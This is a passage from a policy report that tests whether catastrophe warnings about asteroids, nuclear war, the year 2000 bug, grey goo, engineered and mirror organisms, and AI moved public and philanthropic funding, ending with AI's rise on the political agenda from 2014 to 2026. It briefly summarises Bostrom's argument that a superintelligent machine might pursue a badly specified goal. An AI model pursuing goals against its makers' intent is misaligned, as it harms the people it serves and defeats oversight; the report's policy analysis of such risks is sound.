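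Chelyabinsk meets every part of Birkland's definition. Congress held hearings within weeks, and when a member asked what could be done about an asteroid found three weeks before impact, NASA's administrator answered "pray". Two months after the explosion, the White House asked to double the asteroid search budget to $40 million. But the request was part of a plan to capture a small asteroid and move it near the Moon, and engineers had been working on that plan before the meteor. The explosion probably made the request easier to approve. The planetary defence budget kept rising after NASA dropped the capture plan in 2017, so the plan can't explain all of the growth. The next large increase went mostly to DART, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into a small asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit.

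Asteroid 2024 YR4 was more like an indicator than an event. A telescope in Chile spotted it in December 2024. By 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, the highest recorded for an object of its size, about 60 metres. A hit could have wrecked a city. Within a week, further observations had cut the chance to well under 0.01%. The alert got worldwide coverage and set off an international warning procedure, but it ended within two months, too quickly to affect a yearly budget. By then NASA had already asked for more than $250 million a year, mainly to build a space telescope that can find asteroids approaching from the direction of the Sun.

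NASA spent far more on asteroids after it had mostly ruled out the worst case. If known odds had driven spending, the budget would have been largest in the 1990s, when nobody had located most of the kilometre-wide asteroids. The events put asteroids on the agenda and helped produce goals, but large sums came when NASA had a mission to spend them on. This fits Kingdon's account better than a simple model of shock and response.

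### Why attention often stops short of policy

Some disasters may delay the policies that would prevent worse ones. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing Disasters*, published by the London School of Economics, argue that a disaster has two opposite effects on climate policy. It makes voters more worried, which favours cutting emissions. It also destroys wealth and leaves the government with less money and time for other policies while it rebuilds roads and houses. In their model, the second effect can outweigh the first when the damage is very large, and the resulting shortfall in climate policy can last for a decade, while public worry falls back towards its earlier level.

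They illustrate this with the six great storms that hit western Europe in early 1990. Public concern about global warming rose in every country they had data for, and rose most where the storms did the most damage. They then compared Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark, which had an extreme number of disasters that year, with twelve neighbours. From 1990 to 2000, the four averaged 0.3 fewer climate mitigation laws than the twelve, a gap about equal to the average country's total.

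The evidence for the model is thin, and Galanis and colleagues call it an illustration, not a causal test. A gap of a third of a law between four countries and twelve could easily come from chance or from the way the database counts laws. The database lists no mitigation laws in the four countries until 1997, yet Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark were among the first countries to tax carbon, between 1990 and 1992. The more modest claim that disasters don't reliably produce prevention has better support. Galanis and colleagues cite a study of 85 countries in which the frequency and severity of hazards had no general relation to improvements in disaster policy.

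Voters may be part of the reason. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the votes cast there in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but, on average, didn't respond to spending on preparedness, such as flood protection. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

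Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 of future damage. They found that counties with 1% more preparedness spending had about 0.1% less damage over the next four years, or $7.37 saved per dollar. They then added the savings in later years, discounted for interest and for wear on the flood defences. Their margin of error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, so the spending pays for itself even at the low end. Governments presumably choose the best projects first, so the next dollar would save less than the average one.

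Voters may ignore spending on disaster prevention for several reasons. Relief is often paid to individuals, while a flood barrier is shared by everyone. Journalists film rescues but seldom drains. The benefit of prevention may arrive after the president has left office, and no one can see the damage a barrier prevented.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think this underestimates voters. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% said the government should put prevention first and 20% said relief. Even among people who distrust the government, a majority preferred prevention, and the preference held up against arguments for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other measures.

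The two findings are compatible because people can favour prevention when a survey describes it to them, yet fail to reward it when they never hear about it. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Volunteers in an online survey don't have to pay for what they choose, so 69% is probably too high as a guide to votes. But if lack of information is the problem, politicians could earn some credit for prevention by publicising it.

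Voters' neglect of spending on preparedness matters more for global catastrophes than for floods. Relief is little use after a disaster that leaves few survivors, so nearly all the useful spending has to happen beforehand.

### The prevention paradox

In this report, the prevention paradox is the tendency of successful prevention to look like a false alarm because nothing happened. Epidemiologists use the phrase differently, to mean that a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing little for each person in it. When the 2009 swine flu pandemic turned out milder than feared, members of several parliaments accused their governments of overreacting. People still argue over whether the response to the year 2000 bug was an overreaction too.

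Because of the paradox, people can misread the absence of a disaster in favor of either narrative. Someone telling a progress narrative can count a prevented disaster as evidence that the danger was never serious, and someone telling a catastrophe narrative can claim every false alarm as a success. That absence supports neither narrative without a comparison, such as a country that took fewer precautions, or a direct measure of the danger that doesn't depend on the disaster occurring.

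Asteroid researchers can show directly that their search has reduced uncertainty, even though it has not yet saved any lives, because they can list the objects they have found and calculate where each will be in 2100. Someone who stops an attempt to make a virus can show much less, especially if the details must stay secret.

### Four tests of whether a narrative moved money

Because attention, events and budgets often rise together, it is easy to credit a narrative with spending that would have happened anyway. Four tests help to separate the two:

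1. The narrative came first. People were making the argument publicly, or to the officials concerned, before those officials decided to spend.
2. Its wording appears in the budget or the law. A budget line or statute that mentions extinction or catastrophe is better evidence than a minister's speech.
3. A comparable threat without the narrative fared differently. If a similar danger that nobody described in this way got the same money, the narrative probably wasn't needed.
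4. Rival causes explain less. An event, an industry lobby or a security interest may account for the size and timing of the money better than the story does.

Each test is easy to pass by accident. Officials often use a popular phrase to justify something they had already decided, which would satisfy the first two tests. The third requires a fair comparison, which is difficult because no two threats are alike. The fourth depends on considering the right rival explanations. A narrative that passes all four tests probably influenced funding, while one that passes only the first two may have supplied only the wording.

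The asteroid narrative passes the first test because astronomers warned Congress years before the budget grew. It also passes the second, since Congress wrote the threat to humankind into law, but Congress then provided almost no new money for five years.

Volcanoes offer a comparison for the third test. In 2022 Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani argued in *Nature* that very large eruptions are hundreds of times more likely this century than asteroid and comet impacts, yet no government runs a volcanic equivalent of planetary defence. Documentaries about supervolcanoes have also presented a catastrophe narrative, so the lack of one doesn't explain the gap. Unlike asteroids, volcanoes have no agency with spacecraft working on them, and there is no plausible way to stop an eruption. That difference points to the fourth test, on which the asteroid narrative does worst. The narrative can explain the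 goals and probably some of the money, but NASA's own mission plans better explain when the large sums arrived.

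## Nuclear weapons, the year 2000 bug, nanotechnology and engineered organisms

NASA's asteroid budget was small enough for one mission plan to transform it, while the United States spent far more on nuclear weapons. Stephen Schwartz and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, estimated in *Atomic Audit* (1998) that the total was about $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars. People who warned of nuclear war never had money on that scale, and the officials who built the weapons often cited the danger of nuclear war as their reason.

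### Nuclear weapons

The first warnings came from physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb. In December 1945 some of them founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and in 1947 it printed a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight, to show how close they thought humanity was to destroying itself. The Bulletin moved the hands back to 17 minutes in 1991, at the end of the Cold War, and forward to 85 seconds in January 2026. A panel of experts meets and agrees on the time, so the Doomsday Clock is not a calculated indicator, although it looks like one.

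President Dwight Eisenhower offered a rival story in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He first warned that the American nuclear stockpile held many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He then proposed that governments give uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity.

Funding for peaceful uses of nuclear technology followed quickly. Congress let private companies own reactors from 1954, the United States helped dozens of countries build research reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. None of this slowed the arms race, and the American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 by 1960. Some of the peaceful aid also contributed to a weapon. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada,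 using heavy water from the United States.

The best-known warnings of nuclear war came within weeks of each other in late 1983. About 100 million Americans watched the television film *The Day After* on 20 November. In December, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a paper in *Science* calculating that smoke from burning cities could block the sun and cool the land to between −15 and −25°C, an effect they called nuclear winter. Other climate scientists soon found much milder cooling, but severe cooling reappeared in later modeling. The argument is now mostly about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

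It is hard to say what either warning changed. Perhaps a million people had already marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, so the film and the papers joined a movement that was near its peak. Polls taken just after the broadcast found little change in Americans' views on nuclear policy. President Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed", and four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of missiles. Gorbachev said in 2000 that research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. His statement is some evidence that the research mattered, though politicians have an obvious reason to say that they listened to science.

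The collapse of the Soviet Union explains the largest new spending on nuclear safety much better than a narrative does. In late 1991, when thousands of Soviet warheads were spread over several republics, Congress set aside $400 million to help secure and dismantle them, under a law named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Harvard researchers with foundation funding had helped work out the scheme. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up all their warheads by the end of 1996.

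Foundations don't buy weapons, so their grants are a better place to look for the effect of a warning. The MacArthur Foundation set up its nuclear programme in 1984, a year after the film. Its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* counts nearly 2,000 grants since then, worth roughly $550 million. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, credits MacArthur, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Ploughshares Fund with sustaining a community of experts and activists that achieved more with less than people working on any other problem of similar difficulty. Krepon co-founded the Stimson Center, a think tank that depended on those grants, so he is not a neutral judge.

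The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it was leaving the nuclear field. An outside evaluation had found no clear way for its largest nuclear project, which aimed to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, to achieve its goals. The evaluators did not judge its other nuclear work. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*, it gave over $30 million in closing grants from 2020 to 2023. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the largest share of the early grants, $9.2 million, went to sustaining expert discussion of nuclear issues.

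Total philanthropic funding had been falling for some time before that announcement. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, includes a table that lists yearly totals from a database of peace and security grants beside the Doomsday Clock.

| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues | Doomsday Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million | 3 minutes |
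| 2017 | $72.9 million | 2½ minutes |
| 2018 | $83.7 million | 2 minutes |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | 2 minutes |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | 100 seconds |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | 100 seconds |

Funding fell by two-thirds in three years while the experts who set the Doomsday Clock grew more worried. Part of the peak probably reflects when large foundations happened to award multi-year grants. By the end of the period the field depended heavily on MacArthur, which was about to leave. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger*, an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, puts MacArthur's share of the 2021 total at nearly 60%. MacArthur still left after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made repeated nuclear threats.

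In 2025 four funders tried to fill some of the gap. According to its *2025 Impact Report*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Carnegie. The consortium's first open call drew nearly 500 applications, and it chose 12 projects to share $5.44 million. MacArthur alone had averaged about $14 million a year over four decades. Some of the applications may have been weak, but with about one in forty accepted, the funders probably turned away some good ones. Founders Pledge estimates in its online description of its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* that all philanthropists together give only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost about $95 billion a year over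 the decade to 2034.

The four tests therefore give different results for different funders. Warnings came before the arms control treaties, and the preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mentions "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind" by nuclear war. But the Soviet collapse explains the Nunn-Lugar funding better than any narrative does, and the same fear of nuclear war helped secure funding for the weapons, since many officials believed that only a large arsenal would deter an attack. The warnings probably did influence the foundations. MacArthur entered the field when public fear was high and had no military or commercial reason to do so. The figures for 2016 to 2021 suggest that repeating the warning more urgently could not sustain the funding.

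### The year 2000 bug

Unlike nuclear war, the year 2000 bug had a known date. Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so in 2000 a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told senators in 1998 that he had written such programs and had been proud of the space he saved. Peter de Jager, a consultant in Canada, did most to spread the warning, starting with an article called "Doomsday 2000" in the trade newspaper *Computerworld* in 1993.

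The progress narrative of the late 1990s was that computers were creating a "new economy" of permanently faster growth. It never competed with the warning about the year 2000 bug, because anyone who believed it wanted the computers to keep working. Optimists and pessimists therefore supported the same repairs.

Governments and companies spent heavily on the year 2000 bug. The US Commerce Department estimated in November 1999 that Americans would spend about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, the figure Pinker gives for the whole world. In a much-repeated estimate, the consultancy Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Both estimates are rough. Companies counted new machines they would soon have bought anyway, and Gartner sold advice on the problem. In 1998 Congress voted $3.35 billion in emergency money for federal repairs and passed a law to protect companies that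 shared information about their faults.

On 1 January 2000 little went wrong, and people still argue about why. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who led year 2000 work at the consultancy Deloitte, thinks the repairs averted a crisis. He has good evidence that the fault was real. Engineers who set computers' clocks forward saw programs fail. Years before 2000, shops had trouble with credit cards that expired in that year, and a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills in 1997. Some systems still failed despite the repairs. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome. American intelligence agencies lost the use of some spy satellites for a few days because of a mistake in the repair itself.

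The Australian economist John Quiggin, one of the sceptics, argues that most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. He points to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which prepared much less for the year 2000 bug than the United States or Britain did and had about as few problems. The US State Department had been worried enough to let non-essential staff leave its embassies in Russia and three neighbouring countries. Quiggin also points to the many small firms in rich countries that did nothing and had only minor trouble.

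The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people who prepared. Russian power stations and railways relied less on computers, so there was less to break. Countries that started late could also copy other people's methods and use software that American companies had already paid to correct. But Italy was a rich, computerised economy, and its easy escape is hard to explain if the danger was as widespread as the alarm implied. Most likely, repairing the central systems of banks, tax offices and telephone companies was worth the money, and much of the checking of everything else was not. Nobody has worked out how much was spent on each.

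The year 2000 warning passes all four tests more clearly than any other in this section. De Jager's article appeared years before the spending, and Congress named the problem in the budget. Italy and Russia had the same fault but less alarm, and they spent much less. The main rival explanation is that companies feared lawsuits and regulators, but that fear also came from the warning. The tests measure only whether a warning affected spending, so an exaggerated warning can pass all of them.

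### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials measured in billionths of a metre. For this technology, the progress narrative came first. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a plan to coordinate and sharply increase research spending across American agencies. He talked of storing the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. The official brochure was subtitled "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution".

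Two months later Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that genetically engineered organisms, robots and nanomachines might copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, so a small group could do unlimited harm. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

His nanotechnology example, usually called "grey goo", came from *Engines of Creation* (1986) by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler imagined a machine that takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself out of whatever is around it. In ten hours the machines could double 36 times, to about 68 billion. Drexler calculated that they would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the machines never running short of energy or the chemical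 elements they need.

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that no machine could pick up and place atoms one by one, as Drexler's seemed to require. Smalley had also urged Congress to fund the initiative and had good reason to want grey goo forgotten. Drexler replied that Smalley had misdescribed the proposal. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that useful nanoscale factories would not need to copy themselves, so nobody had a reason to build the dangerous kind. This argument did more than the dispute over chemistry to settle whether grey goo was a practical danger.

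American agencies have spent more than $40 billion under the initiative. Research on environmental, health and safety effects received about 3% of the budget in 2006 ($38 million out of $1.35 billion) and about 5% in 2010. Even these figures may be too high. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a group at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, reviewed the 2006 projects and judged that only $13 million, about 1% of the budget, had gone to work highly relevant to risk.

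This safety money paid for research on whether tiny particles of silver, carbon or titanium dioxide harm the lungs, how to measure what factory workers breathe in, and where the particles go when people wash them down the drain. None of it went to stopping self-replicating machines. In 2008 a team in Edinburgh reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused asbestos-like inflammation. The research addressed something like the present-harms critique, and most of the known risk was in the areas it studied.

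When Congress wrote the National Nanotechnology Initiative into law in 2003, it included the grey goo concern. It asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study the responsible development of nanotechnology, including "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices". The academies' reviewers could not predict whether the kind of manufacturing Drexler described was possible, and discussion of the subject largely ended there.

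Joy's warning therefore cannot explain the main budget, which Clinton had announced before the essay came out. It can be credited with prompting a study. Officials and companies had just watched European consumers reject genetically modified food and did not want the same to happen to nanotechnology, which explains even the safety programme better than Joy's warning does. Joy was also just as worried about robots, but they got no safety programme.

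### Engineered organisms from Asilomar to covid

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms until someone assessed the risks. Berg had dropped his own plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart nearly all of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. ORF Middle East, a think tank, credits the meeting with influencing the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and the system of biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide.

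Biologists also predicted a specific benefit, bacteria that produce human medicines, and companies were selling bacterial insulin by 1982. The work proved far safer than Berg's group had feared. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject without passing one. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

The catastrophe narrative at Asilomar passes the tests as an explanation of the rules that followed. The warning came first, the NIH wrote precautions against the feared harms into its grant conditions, and no industry was asking for them. The narrative shifted hardly any funding and covered a narrow subject. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and in the same years the Soviet Union was secretly starting to engineer pathogens for use in war.

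Large sums for protection against epidemics came later, and outbreaks explain most of them.

| Event | New money from the US Congress |
|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Civilian biodefence rose from about $0.6 billion to about $4 billion in a year |
| Bird flu, 2005–06 | $6.1 billion |
| Swine flu, 2009 | $7.7 billion |
| Ebola, 2014 | $5.4 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.1 billion |

Between these surges the routine budget shrank. The federal grant that pays for emergency planning by state and local health departments fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, the year covid reached the United States. That is a cut of about half after inflation. International funding also fell short after covid. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for the next pandemic, but the fund set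 up for this purpose attracted about $2 billion in its first two years. Britain is a partial exception because it backed a new pandemic strategy with about £1 billion in 2026.

The bird flu money stands out in the table because no pandemic had happened. In the summer of 2005 President George W. Bush read John Barry's history of the 1918 influenza and, according to his adviser Fran Townsend, told her staff that the country needed a plan. The book may well have led to billions of dollars in spending. But bird flu was killing people in south-east Asia, and Hurricane Katrina had humiliated the administration that August, so Bush had two other reasons to want to look prepared.

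### The warning about mirror bacteria

The newest warning about engineered organisms concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules can come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Evolution could not produce one, but scientists might eventually make one in a laboratory.

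Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium and that few natural predators could eat it. It could infect people, animals and plants and spread like an invasive species. The 38 scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, and thought that medicines or resistant crops would protect only a small part of the living world. They expected that nobody would be able to build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade.

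Adamala and colleagues include people who had wanted to build mirror organisms, which made the warning hard to dismiss. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a magazine article, describes a February 2019 workshop where some 30 biologists and ethicists picked mirror bacteria as an exciting idea for the US National Science Foundation to support. The foundation awarded a $3 million grant later that year, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* lists the recipients among the warning's signatories. Most signatories say they were sceptical at first. They worked through the problem privately before going public, and the supporting report had reached 299 pages by the time Noema published *The Doomsday Organism*.

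The progress narrative for mirror organisms is weak. Mirror-image molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror organism. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concludes that the organisms offer few foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity and technical ambition. Adamala and colleagues asked for a ban on research that aims to create the organisms, but not on work with the molecules. A roundtable held for the UK government (2025) drew the same distinction and warned that a ban on everything called "mirror life" could stop useful work on medicines and materials.

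Experts disagree more about the size of the danger. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a workshop held in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the warning. Participants said that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing and that views varied on whether mirror cells could survive in nature. One said it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk, while others wanted scientists to agree in advance on technical milestones at which they would stop. Researchers can safely reduce some of this uncertainty by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, without making anything alive.

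Institutions still acted quickly for a hypothetical threat. During 2025 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, according to ECOticias. In October the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, with regulation to follow. The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for national and international frameworks to guard against mirror life.

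Most of these steps are statements. When asked in January 2025 whether Britain would restrict public money for mirror-life research, the science minister, Lord Vallance, pointed to the government's work with researchers and funders (Parallel Parliament, *Molecular Biology*, 2025). The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, still treats mirror biology as a longer-term concept to be understood with help from experts and industry.

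The United States went further with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, which bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. According to a footnote, this includes creating mirror organisms. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called it the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

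The policy has two large gaps in its coverage of mirror organisms. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, and the U.S. government says that stopping all such work would require new legislation. It also allows designing an organism purely on a computer, unless a listed foreign institution takes part. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease specialists object that the wider ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Their objection concerns research on existing diseases, where the benefits are much easier to name.

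The history of funding for mirror organisms provides an unusually good comparison for the tests. In 2019, before anyone had publicly made a detailed case against them, the National Science Foundation paid scientists to work towards creating them. After the warning, foundations refused to fund such work. The danger, whatever it is, had not changed. The warning also came before the American ban, whose text mentions mirror organisms.

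However, that ban stems largely from an order that President Trump signed in May 2025, after years of argument over whether covid had escaped from a laboratory. Officials were going to restrict gain-of-function research in any case, and adding mirror organisms took only a footnote. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the people behind the warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, so the funders had no existing projects to give up.

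### Comparing the cases

Asilomar and mirror bacteria have separate rows here because the warnings came fifty years apart and led to different things.

| Warning | Who gave it | Something specific to fund or forbid | Deadline | Result of the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Physicists who had built the bomb, then climate scientists | Treaties, and from 1991 the dismantling of Soviet warheads | None | Probably moved foundations; events and military aims explain government money better |
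| Year 2000 bug | Programmers and consultants | Repairs to software | 1 January 2000 | Passes all four |
| Grey goo | A software executive, using an engineer's idea | Nothing that anyone was building | None | Mostly fails; led to a study |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The scientists doing the experiments | Laboratory precautions | None, but experiments had stopped | Passes for rules; moved little money |
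| Mirror bacteria | Scientists, some of whom had wanted to build them | The creation of mirror organisms | Perhaps a decade or more | Passes for funders' refusals; partly for the US ban |

A warning from insiders helps most when the insiders control the activity. Berg's group could choose not to do the experiments it feared, and some of the people best placed to build mirror bacteria have signed a paper against doing so. The physicists who founded the Bulletin had no such control because governments owned the bombs. Joy had standing in computing but not in nanotechnology, where leading scientists wanted the new funding.

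Whether a warning came with a specific action matches the results more closely than anything else in the table. Programmers could list the systems that needed repair, and Harvard's researchers could show Congress a plan for the warheads. Joy asked people to abandon a field of knowledge, which no committee could vote on. But the warnings also differed in how much they asked people to sacrifice. Society loses almost nothing by forbidding mirror bacteria, whereas a government that gives up nuclear weapons loses something it thinks keeps the country safe. Five warnings are too few to separate the two explanations, and a funder could reasonably suspect that institutions would have responded to the warning about mirror bacteria much more slowly if a large company had been planning to sell them.

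Only the year 2000 bug had a fixed deadline, and it attracted by far the most money in the shortest time. Managers could not put the repairs off to another year, and everyone knew when the warning would be proved right or wrong. The deadline also let people stop working on the problem, and the White House closed its year 2000 council within months of it. People working on nuclear risk have to ask for money every year to address a danger with no end date, and their funders may decide they have done their share, as MacArthur did after four decades.

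## AI on the political agenda, 2014 to 2026

Warnings of AI catastrophe, like warnings of nuclear war, have no date by which they will be proved right or wrong. Governments mostly ignored the warnings until 2023, took them up that year, dropped much of the language in 2025 and returned to it in the second half of 2026. The argument for the warnings hardly changed, so something else must explain most of these shifts.

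### Who led Congress before ChatGPT

The best evidence on the early years comes from Twitter. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress sent in those years, and 5,773 articles in *The New York Times*. He searched them for the keywords of three frames. The innovation frame covers growth and productivity, the ethics frame covers issues such as bias, accountability and human rights, and the competition frame is mostly about losing ground to China. One keyword was enough to place a message in a frame, and a message could fall under several frames.

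| Frame | Public messages about AI | Congress's messages about AI | *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 90% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 69% |

The newspaper's figures are so high partly because long articles are more likely to contain a keyword. Schiff had no category for catastrophe and notes that an "AI safety" frame became popular only later. In this report's terms, the study compares a progress narrative, the present-harms critique and a story about rivalry with China.

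Schiff then tested whether the public or Congress led the discussion of AI. When the public's messages about AI rose by one standard deviation in a week, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more messages than their weekly average of 6.7, a rise of 22%. Messages about innovation rose 20%. The rises of 13% for ethics and 4% for competition were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Congress had almost no influence on the public, raising its messages by 1% to 3%.

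Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but has no special influence over attention to its ethics. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Members of Congress sent only about two messages a week on AI ethics, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The gap between 20% and 13% may also be chance. People who post under #AI don't represent the public either, since many of them probably work in technology. Schiff warns that the results don't prove causation, because a news event could prompt both groups to write about AI in the same week.

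In early 2017 almost none of Congress's messages about AI touched on ethics, and by the end of 2019 about half did. The share that framed AI as a competition rose from zero to about a quarter. Over the same three years, the share of the public's messages about AI that touched on ethics rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have picked up the subject from someone other than the public, most likely academics, campaign groups, journalists and each other.

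### From *Superintelligence* to Bletchley Park

Nick Bostrom set out a catastrophe narrative about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue a badly specified goal, and that its makers might get only one chance to specify it well. Elon Musk recommended the book and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others in 2015, also praised the book.

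In October 2016, President Obama's White House published a report on AI in which a committee of officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". No major government acted on those concerns for the next six years.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to pause for six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they mentioned "existential threats" in a joint statement. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of all three companies signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton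 and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. Sunak said the next day that his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and within about a week he announced a summit.

The May statement probably worked because it asked for so little. The pause letter made a demand that companies could refuse and governments could call impractical, and nobody paused. People could sign the May statement without agreeing on what to do, which brought in company leaders who would never have signed the letter. But it gave governments a priority without proposing any action.

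At Rishi Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed a declaration on AI. In it, they warned of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test such models, and the delegates backed an international report on the science of AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

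But the declaration begins with AI's enormous opportunities, and the governments also listed fairness, privacy and bias among their concerns. They could include all three accounts of AI because a declaration did not require them to choose. It was harder to represent all three in the guest list. More than a hundred trade unions, charities and researchers signed a letter objecting that the organisers had shut out the people AI already affects, which extended the present-harms critique to who was invited.

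### What senators heard

In Washington, the catastrophe narrative arrived alongside other ideas about AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three ideas running through the hearings: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it on behalf of American values against China's.

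The first of these is almost purely a progress narrative. At the opening hearing, Senator Cory Booker said now was "the best time to be alive because of technology". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, told the senators that general-purpose machine intelligence could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach also shows senators leaving out qualifications. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer or solve climate change, but at a later hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's enormously productive uses.

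Blumenthal also thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he told the hearing that a pause was not going to happen, because companies were in a gold rush. A listener can accept the catastrophe narrative's forecast and reject its policy if they believe a pause is impossible.

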